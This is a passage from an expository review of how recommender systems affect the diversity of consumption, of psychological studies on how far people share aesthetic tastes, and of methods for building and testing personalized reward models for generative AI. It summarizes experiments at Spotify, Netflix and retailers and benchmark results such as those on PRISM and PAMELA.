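The pattern of joint purchases suggests that individual shoppers explored more, although most bought only one item during the experiment, which makes any change in a person's range hard to detect. Buyers in the average top-five product group also bought, between them, from 52 other groups when they saw purchase-based recommendations, and from 36 when they saw none. Similar people explored the same kinds of products, so their wider shopping added little to the variety of total sales.

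Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, predicted from a model that a recommender could introduce each person to something new while introducing many people to the same thing. So customers who credit recommendations with their discoveries may be right even as total sales become more concentrated.

The retailer's and Spotify's results probably conflict largely because the two experiments used different baselines. Suppose four people would choose four different albums without recommendations. A bestseller list leads all four to the same album, while a collaborative filter leads two people to one album and two to another. The filter cuts the number of albums from four to two compared with no recommendations, but raises it from one to two compared with the bestseller list. The retailer made the first comparison and Spotify made the second, so both results could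 hold for the same algorithm.

Holtz and colleagues also suggest that the two studies disagree because one measured diversity by category and the other by sales. That can't explain the disagreement about aggregate diversity, since the Gini coefficient for podcasts also showed less concentration on Spotify. The difference in algorithms is a more plausible additional cause. Spotify's system predicted podcasts from music, whereas the retailer's used what other shoppers had viewed or bought.

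An experiment in an online music store suggests that a recommender's effect on sales diversity depends on its algorithm. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) reports that Matt and colleagues compared several recommenders with a group that received no suggestions. Random suggestions increased the diversity of total sales, and collaborative filtering decreased it. The other systems, including a variant of collaborative filtering trained on different data, had no noticeable effect.

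### What better recommenders did on Netflix

A third possible comparison is between a personalized system and a slightly better one. From February to April 2025, Netflix ran an experiment with 8,559,252 people in which it withheld 60 days of improvements to its recommender from some subscribers and gave them to others. Aridor and colleagues found that the improved system increased total viewing and shifted it away from the biggest hits toward a larger number of moderately popular titles. The least popular titles gained almost nothing.

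They explain this with a model in which the recommender shows a hit whenever it can't identify what a person would like best. Suppose 30% of subscribers would most enjoy some moderately popular film, and an improvement raises the chance of identifying them from 60% to 70%. Then another 3% of all subscribers see that film instead of the hit. For an obscure film that only 2% would like best, a rise from 10% to 30% affects just 0.4%. Better recommendations can't increase the hit's audience, because the system already shows it to everyone who wants it.

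This mechanism is more hopeful than the feedback loop, because a system defaults to popular titles partly for lack of data about each person's taste, and does so less as it gets more data. But the experiment measured what people played, so it doesn't show why they shifted toward mid-popular titles, whether each person's range widened, or whether people's choices became more distinct from one another.

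*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) estimates what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender system entirely. It uses a model of viewing choices fitted to data on two million American users and about 7,000 titles.

| Replacement for the current Netflix system | Estimated change in engagement | Estimated change in the diversity of viewing |
|---|---|---|
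| Matrix factorization, in use about ten years earlier | −4% | large fall |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | large fall |
| Random titles | −16% | minimal gain |

Random recommendations would show people far more of the catalogue but hardly increase the variety of what they watch. People can decline suggestions, so being shown more variety doesn't necessarily lead them to watch more variety. These predictions come from a model rather than from switching the system off, although the model predicted fairly well how viewers shifted between titles in a separate randomized test. Netflix employed nearly everyone who worked on the two studies and has an obvious interest in their conclusions.

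Music charts also count against the simplest version of cultural flattening. Bello and Garcia's *Cultural Divergence in Popular Music* (2021) compared the charts of 39 countries over four years and found that they had grown more different from one another since 2017, a period when streaming was spreading. But charts reflect every way people find songs, so the trend can't be credited to recommenders. Charts also leave out most of the music people hear, and listeners within one country could have become more alike while differences between countries grew.

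### Listening that people choose for themselves

Spotify's records also make it possible to compare different kinds of listening by the same person. In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) studied subscribers' listening over 28 days in July 2019. They separated music people chose themselves, for instance by searching or playing their own collections, from music Spotify selected for them.

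To measure range, they used an embedding, learned from more than 850 million playlists, that places songs close together if they often appear on the same playlists. They averaged the embeddings of everything a person had played and calculated how similar each song was to that average. Unlike entropy, this measure accounts for similarity between songs, so a funk song and a Gregorian chant count as a wider range than two Beatles songs.

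The vast majority of people chose more varied music for themselves than Spotify selected for them. Listeners whose range had widened since July 2018 had also shifted from Spotify's selections toward their own playlists and collections.

Neither finding shows that the recommender narrowed anyone's taste. People may use it when they want more of the same, such as quiet piano music to work to, and search for themselves when they want something new. Suppose someone chooses rock, opera and jazz but lets Spotify supply only ambient music. Spotify's recommendations are narrow, yet they add a fourth kind of music to the person's listening. Comparing recommended with self-chosen listening can't show whether the person's listening as a whole would have been wider or narrower without recommendations.

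The paper's categories also don't quite match its title, because Anderson and colleagues counted charts and playlists made by human editors as music that Spotify had selected. Some of the narrower listening therefore came from lists that weren't personalized.

Range was a fairly stable trait. A person's score in one month correlated at 0.72 with their score the next month and at 0.56 with their score a year later. Among people who played similar amounts of music, those with the widest range were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave Spotify within a year than those with the narrowest. Among users of the free version, they were up to 35 points more likely to start paying. The reason may be that devoted music lovers tend to listen widely and also keep their subscriptions. But if a wide range itself keeps people subscribed, a company that trains its recommender only to get the next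 click is working against its own interest.

### From choosing works to making them

Recommenders select from existing works while generators create new ones, but some of the field evidence should still apply to generators. A generator trained on pooled preferences resembles Spotify's popular list because it offers everyone the same range. Replacing it with one that adapts to each user would probably make people's stories and pictures more distinct, as personalization did for podcasts. The results could still be more alike than what people would make or find without a model, just as the retailer's customers converged compared with shoppers who saw no recommendations.

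Generative models probably have a counterpart to Netflix's popular default too. A model that has seen only a few of a user's ratings must fill the gaps with what other people like. Users with fairly common tastes would benefit first, while those with rare tastes would keep getting something close to the pooled standard. Barlacchi and colleagues found a related pattern in a simulation: the people who bought least hardly changed the range of what they bought, however often they followed recommendations.

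The feedback loop could be tighter in a generative model than in a recommender. In the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, new items kept arriving regardless of earlier choices, and Spotify's listeners can search for songs the system never suggests. But when a user rates only a model's own pictures, they can't vote for a style the model has stopped producing, so further training on those votes doesn't reward that style. A developer could break this loop by adding works from outside the model or by deliberately generating unusual ones.

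The usual measurements would also fail. The Gini coefficient and the overlap between two users are both based on counting identical items, and two generated stories are almost never identical. A million slightly different stories about a lighthouse keeper would score as perfectly diverse. Researchers would have to compare the stories' content and style instead, with the difficulties that embeddings bring.

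Recommenders influence what gets made, but more slowly than generators do, because people still have to respond to them. Chaney and colleagues point out that Amazon and Netflix use data on their customers' behaviour to decide what to produce. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues write in *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production* that most research has ignored the production side of the market. A generator removes both the delay and the need for an audience large enough to pay for the work. Netflix can't recommend a film that nobody thought worth financing, but a generator could write a story for a taste that only one person has, if it can learn that taste.

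## Studies of how far people share a taste

Fitting a model to one person's taste is useful only if that taste differs from other people's. Psychologists have measured how much tastes differ, mostly by asking people to rate faces, pictures and voices. The differences depend heavily on what people are judging, so a pooled standard should fit individual users much worse in some areas than in others.

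### Splitting a rating into shared taste, private taste and noise

Suppose Anna and Ben each rate an ink drawing and a photograph on a seven-point scale, and rate them again a week later. Anna gives the drawing 6 and the photograph 3 both times, and Ben does the reverse both times. Both pictures average 4.5, so they share no preference, but each has a stable private taste. If Anna had swapped her scores in the second week, her first preference would have been noise. Researchers ask for two rounds of ratings because one round can't distinguish private taste from noise.

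Hönekopp applied this method to faces in 2006. Leder, Goller and colleagues used it in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (2016) to compare taste in faces with taste in abstract art. In two sessions a week apart, 95 women rated 100 men's faces and 100 abstract artworks. Shared taste is the variation in ratings that depends on the item alone, because some items get higher scores from nearly everyone. Private taste is the variation that depends on the combination of person and item. The table covers the half of the women who rated by their own taste.

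| Source of variation in the ratings | Faces | Abstract artworks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared taste | 44.7% | 15.9% |
| Private taste | 25.7% | 46.5% |
| Some people giving higher scores in general | 9.9% | 13.2% |
| Noise | 18.2% | 22.6% |

Hönekopp's beholder index divides private taste by the sum of private and shared taste. The index is 0.36 for the faces and 0.74 for the artworks. A second version also counts how generously a person rates overall as private taste, which gives 0.44 and 0.79. Hönekopp himself had found an even split between private and shared taste for faces.

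The index leaves out noise, so an even split doesn't mean that half of all disagreement about faces is personal. *Facial attractiveness*, a review of research on faces, attributes about 25% of the variation in ratings to shared taste, another 25% to private taste, and the remaining 50% to inconsistency within each judge. That is far more noise than Leder and colleagues found. *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2026) also reports that people's ratings of images drifted over time by more than an AI system's error in predicting them.

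The wording of the question also affects how much private taste a study finds. Leder and colleagues asked the other half of the women to rate each item as people in general would, and the index fell to 0.27 for faces and 0.68 for artworks. The two groups' average scores correlated at 0.98 for faces but only 0.64 for artworks, so people evidently know which faces others find attractive. A developer who asks raters which image is better, rather than which one they like, may therefore record less private taste than the raters have.

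### Why people agree about faces and landscapes

Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, compared how far people agree about several kinds of image. People rated how pleasing each image was and, in a separate task, pressed keys rapidly to keep their favourites on the screen. In both tasks, they agreed most about faces, then landscapes, and little about architecture or art.

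*Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* (Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri, 2024) recalculated the agreement from the published data. On average, one person's ratings correlated with the mean of everyone else's at 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for landscapes, 0.40 for interiors, 0.38 for building exteriors and 0.31 for artworks. *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics* (Chamberlain, 2022) gives lower figures for the same study: 66% for faces, 29% for landscapes, 12% for architecture and 8% for art. The gap is about what one would expect if Chamberlain's figures compare people in pairs, since one person's ratings are noisier than an average.

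Vessel's explanation, reported in the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018), is that judgements of faces and landscapes are more likely to affect everyday decisions, which leads different people to value similar features. Few people have such a practical reason to agree about a painting.

This explanation has had mixed success. Bruder and colleagues extended it to voices and predicted the most agreement about lullabies, which exist everywhere, less about pop and the least about opera. But when 62 people rated recordings of 22 trained singers, they agreed as much about opera as about lullabies, and less about pop. Half the listeners liked opera, so many may have had similar ideas of how it should sound, though the differences between fans and other listeners were too small to confirm this. Studies also differ on whether people agree more about faces or landscapes.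 In a large study of twins described below, people agreed more about scenes than about faces.

Agreement can also be learned. Chamberlain cites an experiment in which adults and four-year-olds both looked spontaneously at symmetrical patterns, but only the adults preferred them. A shared taste may therefore come from having seen the same things, and people who grew up seeing different things might not share it.

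### Music, writing and AI-made designs

Private taste accounted for 59% to 75% of the stable variation in Bruder and colleagues' voice ratings. Listeners also disagree within a single genre. In *You don't know a person('s taste)*, Siebrasse and Wald-Fuhrmann (2023) surveyed a representative sample of 2,086 Germans and found four to six patterns of liking among the fans of each of five genres. Some fans preferred the mainstream variants of their genre and others the harder or more sophisticated ones, so a model told only that a user likes metal could still choose badly.

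There is less evidence on writing. *On Elementary Affective Decisions* reports that Richards, a pioneer of research on poetry readers, asked about a hundred literature students to write their impressions of 13 poems and concluded that he had a hundred different verdicts. A later researcher reanalysed those responses, ran two new studies with the same poems, and found statistically significant agreement on 37 of 40 scales. Both could be right, because statistically significant agreement only means more agreement than chance would produce, which still leaves room for large individual differences in taste.

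*DesignPref* (2025) reports that two designers comparing the same pair of AI-made interface designs picked the same one 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If designers split in the same ratio on every pair, 62% agreement would mean that about 75% preferred one design and 25% the other. Preference training with a weak KL penalty could turn that split into almost uniform output. Agreement was higher on forms (72%) than on media players or login pages (54% to 57%), probably because a form has a clearer purpose. Some of the disagreement may be noise.

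### Differences in emphasis and outright reversals

Two people's tastes can differ in degree or in direction, and these differences have quite different consequences for pooling their preferences. Both people may prefer figurative to abstract art, one strongly and one mildly, or one may prefer figurative art and the other abstract. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, tried to distinguish these cases in ten public datasets covering about 20,000 people.

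People mostly liked the same features in faces but gave them different weight. Among 2,501 people who rated the same 102 faces, only 1.6% had preferences that ran against the group's overall, and among 60 people who each rated 5,500 faces, nobody did. For artworks, the 553 people in one dataset varied most in how much they liked abstract compared with figurative art, and 28% had the opposite preference from the group as a whole. Training a model toward a pooled score would change features too much or too little for someone who differs from the group in emphasis, but still in the direction they like. For the 28%, it would shift the balance between abstract and figurative art in the direction they dislike.

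The 28% figure is specific to that set of raters. When 129 students in Japan and China rated some of the same artworks, only 3.1% had preferences that overall ran against the group's, compared with 9.6% in the original dataset. Higashi's data can't show whether culture, age, recruitment or the rating scale caused the difference.

People who disagreed with the group about art were no more likely than others to disagree about fashion or landscapes, and the preferences that Higashi's model inferred were almost unrelated to a person's age, sex or interest in art. These findings suggest that a developer would have to learn a user's taste from that user's own judgements of the same kind of work.

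Taste in art also varied continuously in these data, with most people near the middle, so the two camps in the earlier example of three stories are a simplification. *TASTE* (2026), a study of AI-made graphic design, found no factions among its designers either. In each group of five, one person disagreed with everyone else more than the others did. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found two groups among readers of human and AI stories, with general audiences mostly in one and critics and experts mostly in the other. But those readers came from separate datasets, and differences between the datasets may explain part of the split.

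### Where private taste comes from

Twin studies can test whether private taste is inherited. Identical twins share almost all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so if genes determine which pictures people like, identical twins should agree much more. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* (Bignardi, Smit and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed ratings of abstract images, scenes and faces by 1,547 Australian twins. On average, ratings correlated at 0.64 between identical twins, 0.60 between fraternal twins, and 0.54 between unrelated people of the same sex and similar age.

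People who shared both a genome and a childhood home thus agreed only 0.10 more than strangers did. The gap between 0.64 and perfect agreement overstates how much remains unexplained, because people don't fully agree even with themselves. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, for example, people's two ratings of how dominant a face looked correlated at 0.62, which limits how closely anyone else could match them.

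Genes had a larger influence on typicality, or how closely a person's taste follows the average. They explained 36% of the variation for scenes and about a third for faces, but none for abstract images. Bignardi and colleagues warn against reading this as the heritability of preferences. Someone who likes only deserts and someone who likes only storms may be equally untypical but share no preferences.

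*Understanding trait impressions from faces*, a review, traces individual differences in judgements of attractiveness mainly to experiences that twins don't share. Twin studies count random error as part of that category, so the estimate is probably too high. But if private taste comes largely from what each person has seen and heard, a model that supplies much of what they see will help form the taste it is supposed to learn.

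### When a hit is partly an accident

The rating studies measure what people like when they judge alone, but outside the laboratory people see what others have chosen. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website where 14,341 people, most of them recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they wanted. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the rest at random into eight separate "worlds", where each visitor also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

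All eight worlds started with the same songs and zero downloads, yet different songs became hits in different worlds. Downloads in every world were also more concentrated on a few songs than downloads by people who saw no counts. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment that listed songs in order of popularity, though position on the page may have caused some of that increase, as it does in recommender systems.

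Quality still had some influence. Salganik and colleagues measured it by a song's popularity among people who saw no download counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the others could end up almost anywhere in the rankings. *Leading the Herd Astray* describes a later experiment with 12,207 people in which the researchers displayed the songs' popularity in reverse. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

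Listeners who copy one another can appear to share a taste. Suppose no listener prefers either of two songs, so each downloads whichever has more downloads. The first listener chooses at random and everyone else follows. Everyone in a market then downloads the same song, and each song wins in half of such markets. Someone who saw only one market would take the unanimous choice for shared taste, even though none of the listeners had a preference.

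Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be stronger in real markets, where advertising and critics add to it. How much it affects a reward model depends on how the developer collects votes. Raters who compare two unlabelled outputs without seeing how others voted are like the listeners who saw no download counts. Likes from a page that puts popular works first more closely resemble downloads in the eight worlds. A per-user reward model trained on such likes would also learn the effects of chance, because each person's record would contain the works that happened to be ahead when that person visited the page.

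Blind voting doesn't remove the influence entirely. Past hits helped shape raters' tastes, and raters tend to prefer what is familiar. If different songs and pictures had become popular, the same raters might now give higher scores to different outputs.

### What a pooled reward model loses

Averages can look very reliable even when people disagree. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, the average beauty ratings from two random halves of the raters correlated at 0.976, while one person's ratings correlated with other people's at about 0.40. The reason is that private tastes cancel out in an average. If two people's ratings correlate at c, the average of n people has a reliability of

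nc / [1 + (n − 1)c].

Leder and colleagues' raters agreed about artworks at only c ≈ 0.2, but with about 47 people in each group, the formula gives a correlation of 0.92 between the groups' average ratings, as they found. A developer could therefore recruit a second large panel, get nearly the same scores, and still have no evidence that the scores suit individual users. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025) found a correlation of 0.87 between two panels' rankings of image generators, which is compatible with a great deal of private taste. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) found that AI and people gave weight to similar features of images, but the same caution applies because it compared AI with a human average.

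The beholder index gives a rough estimate of how much each user loses with a pooled reward model. If the model captured shared taste perfectly, its correlation with one person's stable liking would be the square root of the shared portion, √(1 − index). If shared and individual taste both follow bell curves, the chance that the model picks whichever of two random items this person prefers is ½ + arcsin(correlation)/π. The table applies these formulas to the measurements by Leder and colleagues and by Bruder and colleagues.

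| What people judged | Private share of stable taste | Best possible correlation with one person | Picks the preferred item of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 36% | 0.80 | 79% |
| Lullabies or opera | 61% | 0.62 | 71% |
| Pop singing | 74% | 0.51 | 67% |
| Abstract artworks | 74% | 0.51 | 67% |

When a model generates many candidates and shows a user only the highest-scoring one, the correlation also equals the share of the possible improvement that the user gets. A pooled score would deliver 80% of the improvement from a perfect per-user score for faces, and about half for abstract art. Real per-user models have to learn from a few noisy choices, so they would recover only part of the remaining improvement.

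These estimates may overstate the case for pooling people's preferences. Leder and colleagues chose some items that people liked and some that they disliked, because a uniform set makes private taste look more important. A generator's candidates for one prompt are more uniform. *Facial attractiveness* makes the same point about beauty contestants, who are all attractive, so personal taste has more influence on who wins. As models stop producing obvious failures, the choice between outputs should depend more on private taste.

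The figures also depend on who does the rating. The review reports that private taste has a larger share when judges come from different ethnic groups, and most of these studies used narrow samples. Leder and colleagues' raters were heterosexual women aged 19 to 33, mostly psychology students in Vienna. Differences between countries may matter little for faces. *Little Between-Region and Between-Country Variance When People Form Impressions of Others* analysed more than 2.5 million ratings of traits such as trustworthiness and found that culture explained at most 5% of the variance in any trait. But those ratings measured impressions of character rather than liking, and the sample included few people from Africa or Asia and few older adults. Findings from one culture may not hold in another. Chamberlain reports that people's feelings about the objects they associate with a colour predicted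 colour preferences remarkably well among Americans, but not among the Himba of Namibia.

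## Building and testing a reward model for one person

For abstract art, even a perfect pooled reward model would give a user only about half the improvement that a perfect model of that user's own taste could. To recover some of the rest, a developer has to learn the user's taste from the few choices they are willing to make.

### Ten choices and four thousand weights

Arena's pooled image model learned from about 5 million votes, but each individual supplies far fewer. An older set of 33,000 text conversations from the same website came from 13,383 people, an average of about 2.5 each. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) note in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* that a per-user reward model often has only 5 to 15 choices to learn from.

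Ten choices can't determine the weights of even a very simple reward model. Such a model takes the embedding of an output, which in one typical system is a list of 4,096 numbers, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Countless sets of weights would reproduce all ten choices, and many of them would do little better than guessing on the eleventh.

*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) includes a baseline that gives each user a separate small network on top of a shared encoder. On a dataset of preferences between summaries, with 100 choices from each new user, these networks predicted 76.8% of the choices held back for testing, compared with 73.7% for a pooled model. On PRISM, a collection of chatbot conversations rated by 1,500 people from 75 countries, each new user had supplied only about 15 choices. The individual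 networks predicted 52.8% of the test choices in PRISM, barely better than chance, while the pooled model predicted 77.9%.

A choice also doesn't show why the person made it. Someone who picks an ink drawing of a kitchen over a photograph of a glass house may like ink, like kitchens, or dislike glass houses. Ryan and colleagues call this the problem of preference attribution. More choices help only if the differences between the pictures vary from pair to pair.

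### Mixing a few shared rewards

Most solutions use everyone's choices to learn the main ways tastes differ, and use one person's choices only to estimate where that person falls along them. Recommender systems use the same idea to estimate a viewer's taste from other people's histories.

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, apply it in a particularly simple form. Their method replaces the single reward with a small number B of basis rewards, which are the same for everybody, and gives each user i a set of weights:

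rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ₁R₁(x, y) + wᵢ₂R₂(x, y) + … + wᵢ_B R_B(x, y),

where x is the prompt and y the output. The weights can't be negative and must sum to 1. During training, the algorithm adjusts the basis rewards and every user's weights together until the resulting scores fit the recorded choices as well as possible under the Bradley-Terry model. When a new user arrives, it keeps the basis rewards fixed and fits only that user's weights.

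Nobody chooses the basis rewards in advance, and they may not correspond to anything a person could name. But suppose one measures photographic finish and the other measures hand-drawn line. Anna's weights are 0.2 for finish and 0.8 for line, and Ben's are the reverse.

| Picture | Photographic finish | Hand-drawn line | Anna's score | Ben's score | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
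| Photograph | 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Ink drawing | 0 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Photograph traced over in ink | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Anna's score for the drawing is 0.4 + 1.2 = 1.6, which is 1.2 higher than the photograph's. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, she would pick the drawing about 77% of the time, and Ben would pick the photograph just as often. With equal weights, the traced photograph wins as a compromise that neither of them likes best.

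Now suppose Ben is new and the developer has to estimate his weights. Since they sum to 1, only one number is unknown. He compares ten pairs, each with a photograph and a drawing that score as in the table, and picks the photograph eight times. The best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(8/2), or 1.39, which puts his weight on photographic finish at 0.85, close to the true 0.8. If he had picked seven photographs, the estimate would be 0.71. If he had picked nine, it would be 1, the highest value allowed, leaving no weight on line. All three outcomes are quite likely for someone with his taste.

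This is a small example of a general danger with personalized rewards. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that a reward model that learns only from a user's past feedback can overfit it and exaggerate the user's preferences. The paper adds that a generative model can exploit such a reward more easily, because a narrow set of choices leaves more of the reward model's scores unchecked.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) reports that a method closely related to LoRe needed as few as ten comparisons to infer a user's weights. The method also drops the rule against negative weights, so that some users can count against an output what others count in its favour. This seems important for art because, if one basis reward measures abstraction and no other measures its opposite, non-negative weights can represent people who care little about abstraction but not those who dislike it. More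 than a quarter of the raters in one of Higashi's datasets disliked it.

### Prototype tastes and inferred vectors

PAL, which stands for pluralistic alignment, describes a user by an ideal point instead of a list of weights on rewards. It learns several prototype tastes, each a point in the same space as the outputs, and places the user at a weighted average of them. An output scores higher the closer it is to the user's point. For example, if two prototypes are at 3 and 9 on a ten-point scale of colour saturation and the user's weights are equal, the user's ideal is 6, and both a grey picture and a garish one lose points. Bose and colleagues describe a second version of PAL in which the ideal depends on the prompt, and show that this version is a special case of their own formula.

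Variational preference learning (VPL) adapts to a new user without any further fitting. An encoder network turns the user's recorded choices into a latent vector, a short list of numbers that summarizes the person's taste. The reward model then scores each output from its embedding and this vector. During training, the encoder adds random noise to the vector, so the reward model has to give sensible scores for a whole region of possible users, not just those in its data.

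VPL is convenient because its encoder can process a new person's choices in one step, but the benefit of additional choices depends entirely on how well the encoder extracts information from them. When Bose and colleagues gave VPL more examples from each new user, its accuracy hardly improved. They also found signs of overfitting. On PRISM, VPL correctly predicted 64.6% of choices by users in the training data and 58.2% of choices by new users.

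### A taste in words

Ryan and colleagues' method, SynthesizeMe, writes a short description of the user, called a persona. It shows a language model a prompt and two answers, asks it to guess which answer the user preferred and why, and discards the explanations that led to wrong guesses. It repeats this on ten random subsets of the user's choices and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts the user's other choices. The language model writes the persona from these explanations. SynthesizeMe then searches for the past choices that are most informative alongside the persona, and puts both into the prompt of a model that judges new answers for this user.

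A written persona has practical advantages over a vector. The user can read it and object to it, and a developer can use it with a different model. It is less clear whether a few sentences can capture a taste. The persona alone didn't help the largest judge Ryan and colleagues tested, a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters.

| What the judge received about the user | Correct choices on Chatbot Arena | Correct choices on PRISM |
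|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Persona | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Selected past choices | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Persona and selected past choices | 62.0% | 57.0% |

The margins of error are about four percentage points for Chatbot Arena and just over one for PRISM. For this judge, the examples seem to account for the whole gain. Personas did help a smaller judge with 8 billion parameters, perhaps because it was worse at making inferences from examples. All the percentages are low partly because the team kept only pairs on which five automated judges disagreed strongly, which removed the easy cases.

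Facts about a person are a poor substitute for the person's choices. On PRISM, adding users' demographic details improved the smallest judge by about three points and made the largest judge slightly worse. This fits Higashi's finding that taste in art is almost unrelated to age and sex.

### Three tests on the same conversations

Several teams have compared these methods with a pooled model on PRISM, and their results contradict each other. The table shows how often each model predicted new users' choices. The third row comes from *EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which also proposed a method that scored 60.2%.

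| Test | Pooled model | LoRe | PAL | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | 61.0% | 71.0% | 59.0% | 58.2% |
| Rezk and colleagues | 77.9% | 66.0% | 70.7% | 68.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 3-billion-parameter model | 56.6% | 53.6% | – | 58.3% |

LoRe beats the pooled model by ten points in its creators' test but does worse than the pooled model in the other two. The pooled models alone range from 57% to 78%, so differences in data or starting models must affect the scores more than the choice of method does. For example, Bose and colleagues built on the embeddings of an existing reward model, while Rezk and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model. A ten-point gain is also surprising because new users had supplied fewer than four choices each on average. Until another team reproduces that gain, PRISM offers little evidence that these methods beat a good pooled model.

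Personal methods did better in the test on summaries, where Rezk and colleagues measured 82.6% for LoRe and 87.0% for PAL, against 73.7% for the pooled model. Each new user had supplied 100 choices, and the preferences concerned one simple difference in style. Personalization seems to work best when people differ in a few clear ways and have made enough choices to show what they prefer.

Accuracy also depends on how closely the new choice resembles the old ones. Zhang and colleagues split their test cases by how similar the current conversation was to the user's earlier ones. When it was less similar, the accuracy of two methods that infer written personas, one of them SynthesizeMe, fell by 14 and 18 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues' own method, which tries to separate lasting traits from the situation, lost about 4. A user who has rated only portraits may therefore get little benefit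 from personalization when asking for a landscape.

### When varied users make learning easier

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) offers a theory of why some of these attempts succeed and others fail. Kang assumes that rewards have the form used by LoRe, with shared features and user-specific weights, and concludes that a learner can discover the features only if users differ enough for their weights, taken together, to cover every feature that could change which output is best for someone.

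Anna and Ben show why. Call the photograph's lead over the drawing a on the first basis reward and b on the second. If the developer already had their weights, their choices would give two equations:

0.2a + 0.8b = −1.2 and 0.8a + 0.2b = 1.2.

The only solution is a = 2 and b = −2, so the developer has learned what each basis reward measures. If everyone had equal weights instead, both equations would become 0.5a + 0.5b = 0, which holds whenever b = −a, including when both are zero. However many votes such people cast, the developer could not separate finish from line, and the system could not personalize for a new user who cared about only one of them. The developer can identify the shared features because raters disagree, but a pooled model treats that disagreement as noise.

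Kang measures success by regret, the value lost whenever the system shows someone an output that isn't that person's favourite. If the population is varied enough, a simple learner's total regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. Otherwise, total regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. Logarithmic growth is slow, since going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles the logarithm, so too little variety may matter less in practice than the contrast suggests.

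His assumptions also fit taste imperfectly. He assumes that each user's favourite output beats the runner-up by a clear margin, but people often like several pictures about equally. In his main simulation, ten users shared 400,000 rounds of feedback, or 40,000 each on average. The lost value levelled off well before the end, but no real user would make even a tenth of those choices. The theory gives developers a good reason to recruit raters with unusual tastes, but it doesn't show that fifteen choices are enough to serve a new user.

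### Seventy thousand ratings of AI images

The most informative test for pictures is PAMELA, a dataset and reward model from *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026). It draws on about 70,000 ratings by some 200 people. The 5,077 images, 1,977 of them art and 3,100 photorealistic, came from two recent generators, FLUX.2 and Nano Banana. About 15 people rated each image on a slider from bad to excellent, and each person rated 365 images on average. The instructions asked people to consider both how beautiful an image was and how much they liked it. This may have somewhat reduced the differences between raters, because people agree more when they judge quality than when they report their own liking.

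The PAMELA model predicts how a particular person will rate a particular image. It combines embeddings of the image and prompt with descriptions of the image and of the rater's demographics. For each person in the training data, it also learns a vector that captures whatever the other information leaves out. The team also trained it on two older sets of ratings, one of artworks and one of photographs.

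A new user has no learned vector, so the system builds one from the vectors of known users. The new user rates 15 images, and the system averages the embeddings of those images, weighted by rating. It compares this profile with those of known users, finds the five most similar people, and combines their vectors, giving the closest match the most weight.

This way of placing people is fairly crude. Suppose two completely different pictures have embeddings at right angles, and one user rates them 60 and 40 while another rates them 40 and 60. The users have opposite preferences, but their profiles have a cosine similarity of 0.92. The profile also depends on which pictures a person happened to see. Better methods of finding similar users might therefore get more out of the same 15 ratings.

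For 27 new users, PAMELA picked the image that the user had rated higher in 66.3% of pairs, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3, the best of the pooled reward models tested. When Maerten and colleagues left out pairs with similar ratings, PAMELA's accuracy rose to nearly 80%, so many of its errors were on pairs where the user barely preferred one image to the other.

The two-point lead probably isn't due to personalization. PAMELA had trained on ratings from the same study, of images from the same two generators, while the team used HPSv3 without further training. The team also tested PAMELA without any user vector. Averaged over the three sets of ratings, adding the vector lowered the score from 71.9% to 70.6% for new users, who had rated 15 images and were given a borrowed vector, but raised it from 71.2% to 73.1% for known users, who had rated hundreds.

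Maerten and colleagues compared several numbers of ratings per new user on the test data and reported the most favourable, which was 15. Accuracy was between 63.7% and 64.7% with 5 or 10 rated images per new user, and between 64.7% and 65.1% with 20 or 25. More ratings should not make a person's taste harder to predict, so the peak at 15 may partly be luck.

A harder test uses only pairs of images on which users disagreed. PAMELA correctly predicted 61.4% of these choices for known users and 55.2% for new ones, compared with 50% for guessing. This is better evidence of personalization because a pooled model, which gives everyone the same answer, must be wrong about one of any two users who disagree.

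Uneven splits complicate the comparison, however. If four people prefer one picture and two prefer the other, a pooled model that sides with the majority is right 67% of the time without any information about individuals. Maerten and colleagues don't report a pooled model's score on these pairs, so it is hard to tell how much of the 55.2% is personal. More of the result for known users could be a real personal effect. Some of the disagreements must also be noise, which limits how accurate any model could be.

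### The oversaturated look

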